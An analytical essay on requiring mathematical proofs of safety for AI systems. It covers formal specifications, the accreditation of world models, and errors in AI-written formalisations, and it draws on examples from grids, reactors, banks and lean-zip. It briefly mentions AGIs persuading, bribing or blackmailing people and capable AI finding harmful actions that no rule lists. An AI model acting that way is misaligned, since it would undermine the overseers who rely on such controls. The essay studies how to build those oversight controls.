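The inquiry began when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not see the experts' affiliations or the minutes. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, though it had no official figures. It also argued that the public's right to see finished standards does not extend to drafts and minutes. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case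 on 25 November and found no maladministration. For a formula, a drafting record would be useful as well as fair, because if the grid specification had no exception for hospitals, a court would want to know whether the drafters had rejected one or forgotten it.

### When the formula and the statute disagree

Governments already apply some laws through software. The French tax authority calculates income tax with a program written in its own language, M, which dates from 1990. *Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, introduced a language for translating such laws into code more reliably. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and put each piece of code next to the paragraph it translates.

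Catala programs are also structured like statutes, with a general rule followed by exceptions. US tax law, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home, but many married couples can exempt up to $500,000. In Catala, the first figure is the rule and the second is an exception. If two exceptions apply and the law does not rank them, the program reports a conflict instead of applying one. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the French government's official implementation of the family benefits rules while translating those rules into Catala.

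They could call it a bug because the statute prevails over the software. Similarly, a regulation normally gives way to the act that authorises it. US courts have become stricter about this since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. But the Court recognised that a legislature can give an agency discretion, for instance by using the word "reasonable". A legislature that wants an agency's formula to survive a legal challenge should say explicitly that the agency chooses the numbers.

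A proof requirement would weaken the statute's priority over the formal specification in practice, because the hardware would apply the specification before any judge saw the case. Tegmark and Omohundro present this as an advantage, since their provable contracts make violation physically impossible and so don't rely on the owner's fear of a court.

If the formula is too lax, a dangerous grid controller can run with a valid proof, and the courts can intervene only after someone complains or there is a blackout. If the formula is too strict, it might prohibit briefly disconnecting one district to save the whole grid. A human operator could break a bad rule in an emergency and justify the decision afterwards, but the controller could not. The regulator would need a way to grant exemptions quickly, and attackers would try to exploit it.

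The EU's approach to standards suggests a reasonable compromise. An accepted proof would let the developer run the system, but it would not settle whether the developer had complied with the statute or was liable for damage. Developers would therefore still face some uncertainty after an expensive proof. Protecting those who relied on the formula in good faith from fines, but not from compensation claims, would reduce that uncertainty.

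### Who can change the formula

In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, a meta-contract is a formal rule about how people may create or modify other contracts. It might define a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law, and the highest-level meta-contracts might encode basic human values. Tegmark and Omohundro do not say who would vote or who would write the highest level. Requiring contracts to obey local law also raises the original difficulty again, because somebody would first have to formalise that law.

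Provable contracts generalise the smart contracts used on blockchains, one of which shows what can happen when a formula contains a loophole. In 2016 investors put money into the DAO, a fund on the Ethereum blockchain whose terms gave its code priority over any description of it. An attacker used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency. The fund's rules offered no adequate remedy, so most Ethereum users adopted new software that moved the money back. A minority refused and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic. The people who could persuade others to change their software therefore had the final power of amendment, although no contract had given it to them.

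Under a proof requirement, chip makers might have power over the specification, because they can update the hardware that enforces the rules. To keep control, a legislature would have to set out in advance who signs an update and make sure that the chips accept no other signature.

Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AGIs could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and that small groups with too much power become targets. Requiring signatures on the specification from several institutions, such as the agency, a parliamentary committee and a court, would make a malicious change harder but would delay urgent repairs.

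Proofs can speed up some changes to a specification. If the regulator increases the minimum following distance from 60 to 103 metres, a checker can confirm that every car obeying the new rule also obeys the old one. A meta-contract could let the agency tighten a rule alone and require wider agreement to relax it. But a stricter rule is not always safer. A complete ban on disconnecting customers is stricter than a conditional ban, and it could black out the country. A self-contradictory specification is the strictest of all, because no system can meet it. The meta-contract would therefore have to stop the agency from forbidding emergency actions on its own, and require it to show that at least one useful system could meet the new rule.

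### Testing a specification before it binds anyone

A vacuity test looks for rules that hold only because their conditions are never met. The French rules for Coq require a developer to show that the hypotheses can all be true together. A regulator should also check that each condition in the specification can arise. The rule "if demand exceeds 90 gigawatts, start the reserve stations within 10 seconds" has no effect on a grid where demand never reaches 90 gigawatts. Another test is to delete one clause at a time. If exactly the same systems pass without it, the clause is redundant or its author made a mistake.

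Regulators should also test the specification on trivial systems. A car that stays parked will not hit anyone from behind, so it would pass a rule that covers only rear-end collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this problem by requiring their interpretation of the law to be useful as well as sound. They reject one cautious reading of the duty of care, which lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic.

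Known cases can reveal both kinds of error. The car rolling down the hill is a simple one, because everyone agrees on the answer and the first formula gives the wrong one. For the grid, engineers could collect records of past blackouts and near misses, along with days when operators made difficult but correct decisions. The specification should reject the bad decisions and allow the good ones. A solver can then generate pairs of nearly identical situations on either side of the legal line, and lawyers can judge whether the line is in the right place. The regulator should keep some cases secret until the draft is finished, or the drafters may write a formula that fits only the examples they have seen.

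Two teams could also formalise the same statute separately, and a prover could search for situations where their versions disagree. Each disagreement exposes an error in a team's version or an ambiguity in the statute. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have missed the same exception.

Few members of the public can read a formal specification, but many could comment on its effects. A regulator could publish a plain-language version and a simulator that lets people try their own scenarios. A haulage company could object that the formula for following distance cuts a motorway's capacity by 40%, and a hospital could check whether the grid controller might disconnect it. Someone would still have to confirm that the plain-language version matches the formula. These tests are designed mainly to catch honest mistakes. A drafter who wanted to hide a weakness would choose one that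 the known cases did not cover, as the compromised NIST standard for random numbers suggests. Specifications written by AI systems raise the same worry.

### Can anyone formalise safety?

Some critics think that no amount of testing will help, because a formula cannot capture the concept of safety. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the underlying argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but the legislators may never have thought about toy cars or roller skates. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and when a new one arises they may have to choose between aims that had never conflicted before. Hart concluded that general words have an "open texture". A formula makes all of these choices in advance, whereas Hart argued that words such as "reasonable" let courts make some of them later.

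Tegmark and Omohundro largely avoid the difficulty by starting with narrower harms. They suggest that researchers work on problems with clear specifications before anyone tries to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". They consider it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That would be valuable, but a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials. The specification rules out one way of breaking in but doesn't formalise most of the legal concept of unauthorised access.

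The reply works best where the harm depends on a few measurable quantities and people broadly agree on what counts as harm, as with following distance and grid frequency. It works less well for another of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, a biochemical design system that produces only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Safety here depends on the dose, the patient and biology that nobody fully understands. A rule against making DNA sequences from a list of known pathogens would be much easier to write, but it wouldn't cover a new one.

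A legislature could still require proofs for a list of narrow harms, as long as it did not treat the list as a definition of safety. A capable AI system pursuing a goal may find harmful actions that nobody thought to list, and more proofs about the listed harms would not stop it. The law would therefore also have to keep the general duty not to create unreasonable risk, with people judging whether a system creates such a risk.

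## How a world model is approved for use

Regulators who rely on models approve each one for a stated use and a stated range of conditions, rather than as true, because no model matches reality completely. The law can define what counts as safe, but a world model has to match facts the law can't decide, such as how a power station behaves when its cooling water freezes.

A model that ignores voltage might still predict how far a grid's frequency falls in the ten seconds after a power station fails. The same model would have been useless for the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which investigators for Europe's grid operators traced to voltages that rose out of control.

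### How the US military accredits a simulation

The US Department of Defense (DoD) cannot test every weapon against every enemy, so it takes some of its evidence from simulations. DoD (2024) divides the approval of a model into three activities. Verification establishes that the program matches its developer's description of the model, mostly through ordinary software checks rather than formal verification. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for the intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the model for that use.

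DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives the detailed procedure for simulations that stand in for live tests. For the grid's world model, M, it would go roughly like this:

1. The accrediting body writes its acceptance criteria at the start. It might require M to predict the lowest frequency after a station failure to within 0.05 Hz. At the DoD this body is the agency that runs the operational tests, not the manager responsible for developing the simulation.
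2. The model's developers name the quantities they will compare with reality and the conditions they will vary. They also list conditions they will leave out that could affect the result, such as ice on power lines.
3. They calculate how many tests they need and collect data from the real system. Data that they used to build, fit or train the model cannot also validate it. If they tuned M to the station failures of the past decade, they need other failures to test it on.
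4. They compare predictions with results and estimate the remaining uncertainty. More tests reduce random errors but not a constant error in the model.
5. The accrediting body accepts or refuses the model for the stated use. For major programmes, a separate Pentagon office reviews the plans and analyses the results itself.

The hardest cases are conditions for which nobody has real data. DoD lets developers test parts of the model separately, compare it with a more detailed model, consult experts or extrapolate from physical laws, as long as they state the limitations. The accrediting body may still have to refuse the model for those conditions. It also cannot assume that two accredited models stay accurate when combined, because their assumptions may conflict. M would probably combine separate models of weather, demand and power stations, so the regulator would need evidence about the combination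 too.

At DoD, the Defense Intelligence Agency, rather than a weapon's developers, has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement. A grid company is poorly placed to judge what a hostile state could do to its sensors, and it saves money by assuming the state could do little.

### The procedure for medical devices

Medical regulators use a similar procedure that ties the amount of evidence to the risk. It comes from V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). That edition is still current, and ASME (2026) has added a worked example about part of a knee implant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation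 in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), on the standard. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, went through the guidance's nine steps in a webinar of the same title.

The applicant starts with a question of interest, which must be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. In Pathmanathan's example, the question is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial load. A suitable question for the grid would be whether the frequency stays above 49.5 Hz if the two largest stations fail within the same minute.

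The next step is to define the context of use, which covers what the model will predict and what other evidence will help answer the question. M might predict the lowest frequency in the 60 seconds after the failures, for national demand between 20 and 60 gigawatts, with records of past failures as additional evidence.

The applicant then assesses the model risk, which combines the harm a wrong answer could do with the model's influence on that answer. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* explains that a wrong answer about an artificial heart valve does the same harm however the manufacturer reached it, but a simulation has more influence if it replaces laboratory tests than if it supplements them. Under a proof requirement, M's influence would be close to the maximum, because only M connects the proof to the real grid. If the regulator also required field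 trials, M would have less influence and the applicant would need less evidence for it.

*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the evidence needed. Developers run the software on problems with known exact answers, estimate the numerical error in their calculations, and compare the model's predictions with experiments. A more complex model is not necessarily more credible, since it usually has more uncertain inputs. The applicant must also show that the experiments are relevant to the context of use. For example, a model of how bone changes around a hip implant may have passed laboratory tests on synthetic bone, but surgeons will put the implant into people of many shapes and ages.

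The closer the model's predictions come to a dangerous value, the more accurate the model has to be. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* applies this to a simulation of blood flowing through a nozzle, where the acceptable error depends on the gap between the predicted stress and the stress that damages blood cells. Similarly, an error of 0.1 Hz in M would be harmless if M predicted a lowest frequency of 49.8 Hz, but not if it predicted 49.55 Hz.

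Before running the tests, the applicant sets a target for each kind of evidence and can ask the FDA to comment on the plan. Afterwards the applicant argues that the results are good enough, even if some missed their targets, and the FDA decides. The guidance does not set a minimum level of credibility for every model. According to the nozzle study, deciding whether a model has enough validation "is often subjective".

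Engineers also use the V&V 40 procedure for simulated patients, on which they test devices that automatically adjust a critically ill person's treatment. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* covers this use, which is the closest medical parallel to the grid because the controller and the simulated patient react to each other. A small error in the model can therefore grow.

The device guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not models based only on data. Several of the world models Dalrymple and colleagues envisage would be partly or wholly machine-learned, so an AI regulator could not adopt the guidance unchanged. The FDA has a separate seven-step framework for AI models used in decisions about drugs. According to DiMe, a digital medicine society, it follows the same pattern of question, context, risk and evidence.

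### Reactors, banks and driverless cars

In three other fields, regulators accept a model on which a company's claim of safety or solvency depends.

| Model | Who approves it | Main evidence | Outside the validated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident codes (US) | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Experiments, an uncertainty analysis and full documentation | The operator needs a new justification or a different approved model |
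| Banks' models of trading losses | The bank's supervisor | Daily comparison with actual results | The bank holds extra capital or goes back to a standard formula |
| Simulators for fully automated vehicles (EU) | A national vehicle approval authority | Comparison with physical tests, and records of how the simulator was built | The manufacturer needs track and road tests |

Nobody can stage a serious loss of coolant in a working nuclear power station, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on computer codes to show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200 °F during such an accident. Operators have two ways to allow for error. They can build the model on the cautious assumptions listed in *Appendix K to Part 50* of the US federal regulations (eCFR), such as that the reactor had been running at 2% above its licensed power. Or, according to NRC guidance, they can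 use a realistic model, quantify its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. Under the NRC's review plan, reviewers examine how the developers chose the accident scenarios, how well the code matches test data, and the user manual. Several power stations can then use the same approved code.

Approval did not keep errors out. In 1996 Westinghouse, a reactor and fuel supplier, found that two parts of its approved fuel code were not cautious enough for fuel that had spent a long time in a reactor, according to a later NRC notice. A later, bigger problem was that uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, and Westinghouse's models did not properly account for this. The NRC warned the industry about this in 2009. In December 2011 Westinghouse reported that the effect could raise the peak temperature in an accident at one plant by more than 100 °F, according to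 Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*. The NRC then asked 11 plants for information to make sure they could keep operating with enough safety margin.

No accident resulted, and the NRC at least had a procedure for the error. Under the rule in the eCFR, a company must report, at least once a year, any error that affects the calculated temperature. If errors add up to more than 50 °F, it has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for dealing with them. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, so these figures may change. An AI regulator could set a similar threshold for M, perhaps 0.05 Hz. But a reporting deadline only helps once somebody has calculated the size of the error, and Westinghouse produced its figure about two years after the NRC's warning.

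Banks get much faster feedback. Since 1996 the international Basel rules have let them use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses, if their supervisor approves. The basic test counts "exceptions", which are days when the bank loses more than an amount that its model predicts it will exceed on only one trading day in 100. A correct model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or roughly a year. A bank with five or more needs extra capital, and at ten the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. The test is weak even for such a common event, because a model whose exceptions happen twice as often as it predicts still has a 44% chance of showing four or fewer in a year.

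Under the newer Basel rules, which the EU postponed to January 2027, a bank that cannot produce enough real prices for some risk must hold capital against an extreme scenario for that risk. A trading desk whose model fails its tests must use the regulator's standard formula. A developer under a proof requirement would have no such fallback unless the regulator wrote one, for example a very cautious generic grid model.

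The best-known failure is JPMorgan Chase's loss of about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The trading unit responsible had exceeded its risk limit in January, and a new model brought it back under the limit by roughly halving the reported risk. The bank's own review group had approved that model. JPMorgan's internal investigation later found that staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets, one of which divided by a sum instead of an average. Models that supervisors had approved were not reliably better. The European Central Bank re-examined models at 65 banks in a review that ended in 2021. On balance, the errors it found had favoured the banks, and its corrections added about €275 billion to the total used to set their capital requirements.

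Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, lets manufacturers of fully automated vehicles use simulation as part of their safety evidence. The manufacturer documents the simulator's data, assumptions and limits, the competence of the people who built it, and how well it reproduces physical tests. The approval authority assesses all this and can run its own tests.

The main danger is that a world model can be accurate in what it simulates and still omit the situation that causes an accident. The EU regime is too new to have a well-known example, but an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates the problem. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which struck her and stopped. The robotaxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.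 Even a simulator that reproduced the car's braking perfectly would not have helped unless someone had thought to simulate a person under the car.

Of the three, the nuclear procedure is the best starting point for a proof requirement. It deals with accidents too rare to observe, and it lets one approval serve many sites while keeping a duty to report errors. The banks' daily comparison is worth adding wherever a model also predicts ordinary events.

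### What a clean record can support

The EU vehicle regulation suggests a target of at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, and the grid controller is certified for at most 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. If failures occur at random, a regulator who watched one grid instead of using a model would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years, to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶. This figure comes from the same formula used to judge a software tool by its past use. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 years. Watching 340 grids for a year would be equivalent only if the grids faced similar conditions but not the same storms.

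Dalrymple and colleagues mention a simpler version of this reasoning, in which a car that drives a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the same formula, that record gives only 63% confidence in the conclusion. They also point out that the inference could fail if human drivers began to behave more aggressively around automated cars.

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this approach for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing cannot establish the failure rates that aircraft need, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, in any practical amount of time. Running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates does not solve the problem, because nobody can test at such low rates whether the programs fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future. Someone who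 starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of surviving another s hours at

t / (t + s).

Ten years on the grid without a failure would therefore justify only a 50% chance of ten more, while the certificate implies 92%. Those ten years would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate limit of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is 34 times the certificate's limit, so the rest of the assurance has to come from M.

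M can supply some of it because its parts are easier to observe than a blackout. Suppose each of the two largest stations fails without warning once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both stations fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. Ten years of records would contain about 88 failures of each station, enough for a fair check of the once-in-1,000-hours rate. But suppose 1% of one station's failures have a cause that also stops the other. Joint failures would then happen about once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often, and there is a 42% chance that ten years of records would include none.

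On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike in Britain, an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired station lost output almost together, and many small generators disconnected too. The grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts but had backup for only about 1,000, and around 1.1 million customers lost power. The regulator should therefore require separate evidence about shared causes of failure. Where the records leave the rate of joint failure uncertain, the world model M should use the highest rate consistent with them. In this case that rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the developer would have to prove that the controller copes with losing both stations.

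### Can anyone model the world well enough?

All these procedures assume that somebody can build a usable model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody can do so for most of the AI threats that matter. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

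Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A simulation would also need measurements of the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that proofs about DNA would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson expected AI to help with proving but doubted the models and measurements, so the AI-written proofs of 2026 do not answer this objection.

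Dickson makes the task harder than it has to be. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that Tegmark and Omohundro's example was a DNA synthesiser that cannot make *certain* pathogens. That requires a list of sequences and a model of the machine, not of the human body. In a reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro says that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible. Another commenter objects that engineers rarely derive anything from those laws. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Omohundro's point about design is more persuasive, at least for machines, because engineers can choose a simple design for a machine but have no such control over the public.

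To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a set of possible behaviours. M would allow any pattern of demand between 20 and 60 gigawatts that changes by at most 1 gigawatt a minute, rather than predict a single pattern. The proof would have to cover every pattern allowed. This works for ordinary crowds, whose behaviour has limits that engineers can measure, but not against someone who can break those limits on purpose. A hacker in control of a million 2-kilowatt water heaters, for example, could add 2 gigawatts in a second. The regulator could widen the set to include this, but if the set becomes too wide, no controller can be proved safe.

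Deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as the NRC's extra 2% of reactor power, cover errors in physical quantities when engineers know which direction is worse. For a power grid, they may not know. The Iberian grid collapsed when demand was ordinary, so assuming high demand is not always cautious. Even several pessimistic assumptions together can miss a danger that the model leaves out, as they would have in a model of the Iberian grid that omitted voltage.

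Monitoring helps when a model was accurate at the time the regulator approved it but has since become outdated. As drivers switch to electric cars, for example, evening demand may gradually move outside M's range, which gives the operator time to withdraw the controller. Sudden failures leave much less time. If the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz per second, it drops from 50 to 49.5 Hz in one second, so the backup has to take over automatically and must not depend on M. An attacker who falsifies the sensor readings could prevent the backup from taking over. Monitoring is also of little use against irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen.

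The remaining reply is to prove safety only in narrow domains and stop the system from leaving them. Omohundro wants infrastructure that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break, for example by extracting cryptographic keys. That could work well for a chip or a lock if the specified class includes the actual attackers. It works badly when the harm happens elsewhere. One commenter imagines a program that triggers an unknown bug in a remote database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every server the program might reach. Omohundro gives a similar example, in which criminals take control of many self-driving cars and block the roads. A proof that each car never hits anything would still hold, so Omohundro calls for models of the larger system as well.

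Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the regulator needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try, while the AI only needs one good enough for a single plan to succeed.

A regulator could probably accredit a model of the grid's response to station failures, with stated limits on demand, weather and attack. But a general chatbot's effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers, and the procedures for weapons, implants and reactors give no reason to expect that any current model of those effects would pass. If the law strictly requires a proof, a regulator that refuses the model also bans the system. To avoid that, a legislature would have to limit the required proof to the parts that engineers can model,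 such as the controls on the chatbot's hardware, and demand other evidence about the rest.

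## Specifications and world models built by AI systems

A complete model of a national grid would describe thousands of lines, stations and protective devices, and people write formal definitions slowly. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand. They wrote no proofs, and most of the 50 were among the easiest to state. AI writes proofs much faster. In Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced programs with correctness proofs for 95% of 423 Lean specifications. When AI writes the proofs this quickly, specifications and world models become the slow part, and developers will want AI to write those too.

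### ARIA's change of course

In the UK, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is backing this idea with a £59 million programme. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the programme, which ARIA outlines in *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan was close to a proof requirement. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies those guarantees.

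In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for its modelling tools, but it stopped the selection and moved £18 million to the tools themselves. Dalrymple had decided that general models would soon have many of the specialised AI's abilities. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity.

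In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Fleets of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) would write the models, specifications and proofs, while a small human team steered and audited them. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She concedes that how much work people can hand over still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are.

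Some of the knowledge in a world model also has to come from people. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 drug supply chain professionals for its modelling work.

### How a sentence becomes a formula

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. Suppose a grid rule reads: "The reserve must always cover the loss of the largest power station." To translate it into Lean, an AI would roughly:

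1. pick out the quantities, here the reserve and the largest station's output, and give each a type;
2. settle what the sentence leaves open, such as whether a station that needs ten minutes to start counts as reserve;
3. find definitions in a library or write new ones;
4. write the formula, run it through Lean and repair any errors;
5. compare the result with the original sentence.

The output might be:

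```
def enoughReserve (reserve largest : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, reserve t - largest t ≥ 0
```

In words, the reserve minus the largest station's output is at least zero at every time t. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but `Nat` contains only the whole numbers from 0 upwards, so Lean calculates 700 − 900 as 0. The formula is therefore true of every grid, including one with no reserve, and a developer could prove it in one line. Writing `largest t ≤ reserve t` would fix it.

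That error came from the choice of type. Ambiguity is harder to spot, because the formula may be correct for one reading of the sentence. Browning and colleagues found that mathematicians often leave out conventions that experts take for granted, and had to ask some authors what they meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve. That rules out a perfect translator for every text, but an agency translating one grid rule can ask the people who wrote it.

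Library definitions can also differ from textbook ones. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook claim that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. Lean's Mathlib library assigns the inverse 0 to any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions of the AI's translation but does not contain the identity matrix, so the translated claim is false.

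Repairing a translation's compile errors can also change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate 227 textbook statements into Lean. Without Lean's error messages, 54 translations compiled, and 45 of those also passed a check on their meaning by two AI judges. With the error messages, 203 compiled and 127 of those passed. The number that compiled but failed the meaning check rose from 9 to 76.

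### How often the meaning changes

Error rates depend heavily on the material. *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025) describes using AI to translate 488 mathematics problems, many from competitions, into Rocq, which produced 478 valid statements. An expert compared 50 of them with existing Lean versions and found six discrepancies. *Agentic approach for neural theorem proving in Rocq* (Baudart, Gallego Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Rocq statement was a correct reading of the problem in all six cases. Finding no errors in 50 statements is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The task was also fairly easy, because the models could consult Lean and Isabelle versions of each problem.

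Results for university mathematics were worse at first. When Zhang and colleagues added search and drafting tools to GPT-5.2, it produced 198 statements that compiled. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of them, or 27%, did not mean what the textbook meant. A review of translations by newer models found far fewer errors, one by GPT-6 Astra and three by Claude Opus 5.5, or about 0.5% and 1.4% of each model's translations that compiled. These figures are minimums, because the review covered only translations that an AI judge had already rejected. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

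A law that let only humans write specifications would not eliminate misformalisation, because people make many mistakes too. After Browning and colleagues had reviewed their 50 handwritten statements, AI auditors found errors in 11 of them. The maintainers of FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026.

AI systems do poorly at writing specifications for software, whose requirements resemble a grid specification more closely than textbook mathematics does. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can repair real software with machine-checked proofs, an audit rejected 58% of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for repairs that worked. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), when models received a requirement together with faulty code, only about a quarter of the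 specifications they wrote were correct, and some described the faulty code instead of the requirement. A regulator should therefore ensure that whoever writes the controller's specification does not see its code.

### What "checked in Lean" covers

After OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers, Xena listed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". They are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a kernel bug. Software can largely answer the last three, but a reader has to answer the first. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

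Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills more than ten thousand pages. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

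According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a famous theorem, because a garbled version would probably be false. But a successful proof is little evidence that a safety specification is right, because a mistake often makes a specification easier to satisfy, as in the reserve formula.

A checked proof can also make unchecked claims seem credible. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Xena's questions to 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files prove. Bastounis and colleagues found a related mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but some of its steps differ from those in the written paper, so it doesn't confirm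 the paper's argument. If a developer submitted a readable safety argument alongside a formal proof, the regulator would have to check that argument separately.

### The lean-zip case

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the verified compression software that Gopinathan tested. In a March talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura described the code as proved "for every possible input". One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under one gigabyte. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip does compress files, and it passed ordinary tests, but anyone accrediting the specification would need to notice this omission.

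The two bugs that Gopinathan found with Claude's help were elsewhere. No theorem covered the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used this figure without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose contents were recorded as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime and occurred when a size in bytes was close to the largest number the computer could represent. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own use, which pushed the total past that maximum and wrapped it around to about 23. The program then reserved 23 bytes of memory and tried to read far more data into them.

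Gopinathan had removed the theorems and documentation beforehand, in case Claude gave up too soon after learning that the code was verified. An accrediting body could do the same when it asks AI models to attack a component. It should also require a list of everything that no theorem covers, which for lean-zip would have included the archive reader.

### Why a second AI is not enough

A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification matches the law, so a regulator might use another AI to check. Zhang and colleagues used two AI judges to check translations, and when both accepted one, human reviewers agreed about 96% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues warn that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the second judge's agreement is not independent confirmation. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted 1,309. In *Vero* (2026), which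 tests AI agents on verified software, two AI auditors' findings overlapped heavily, which could mean that both found most of the errors or that both missed the same ones.

Even rare errors add up in a large model. Suppose an AI writes 5,000 definitions for the grid and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the good definitions will miss 5 errors and send people 540 definitions to examine, of which only 45 are wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the general formula, under which false alarms make up a larger share of rejections as the AI author improves. People who see 11 false alarms for every real error may stop looking carefully.

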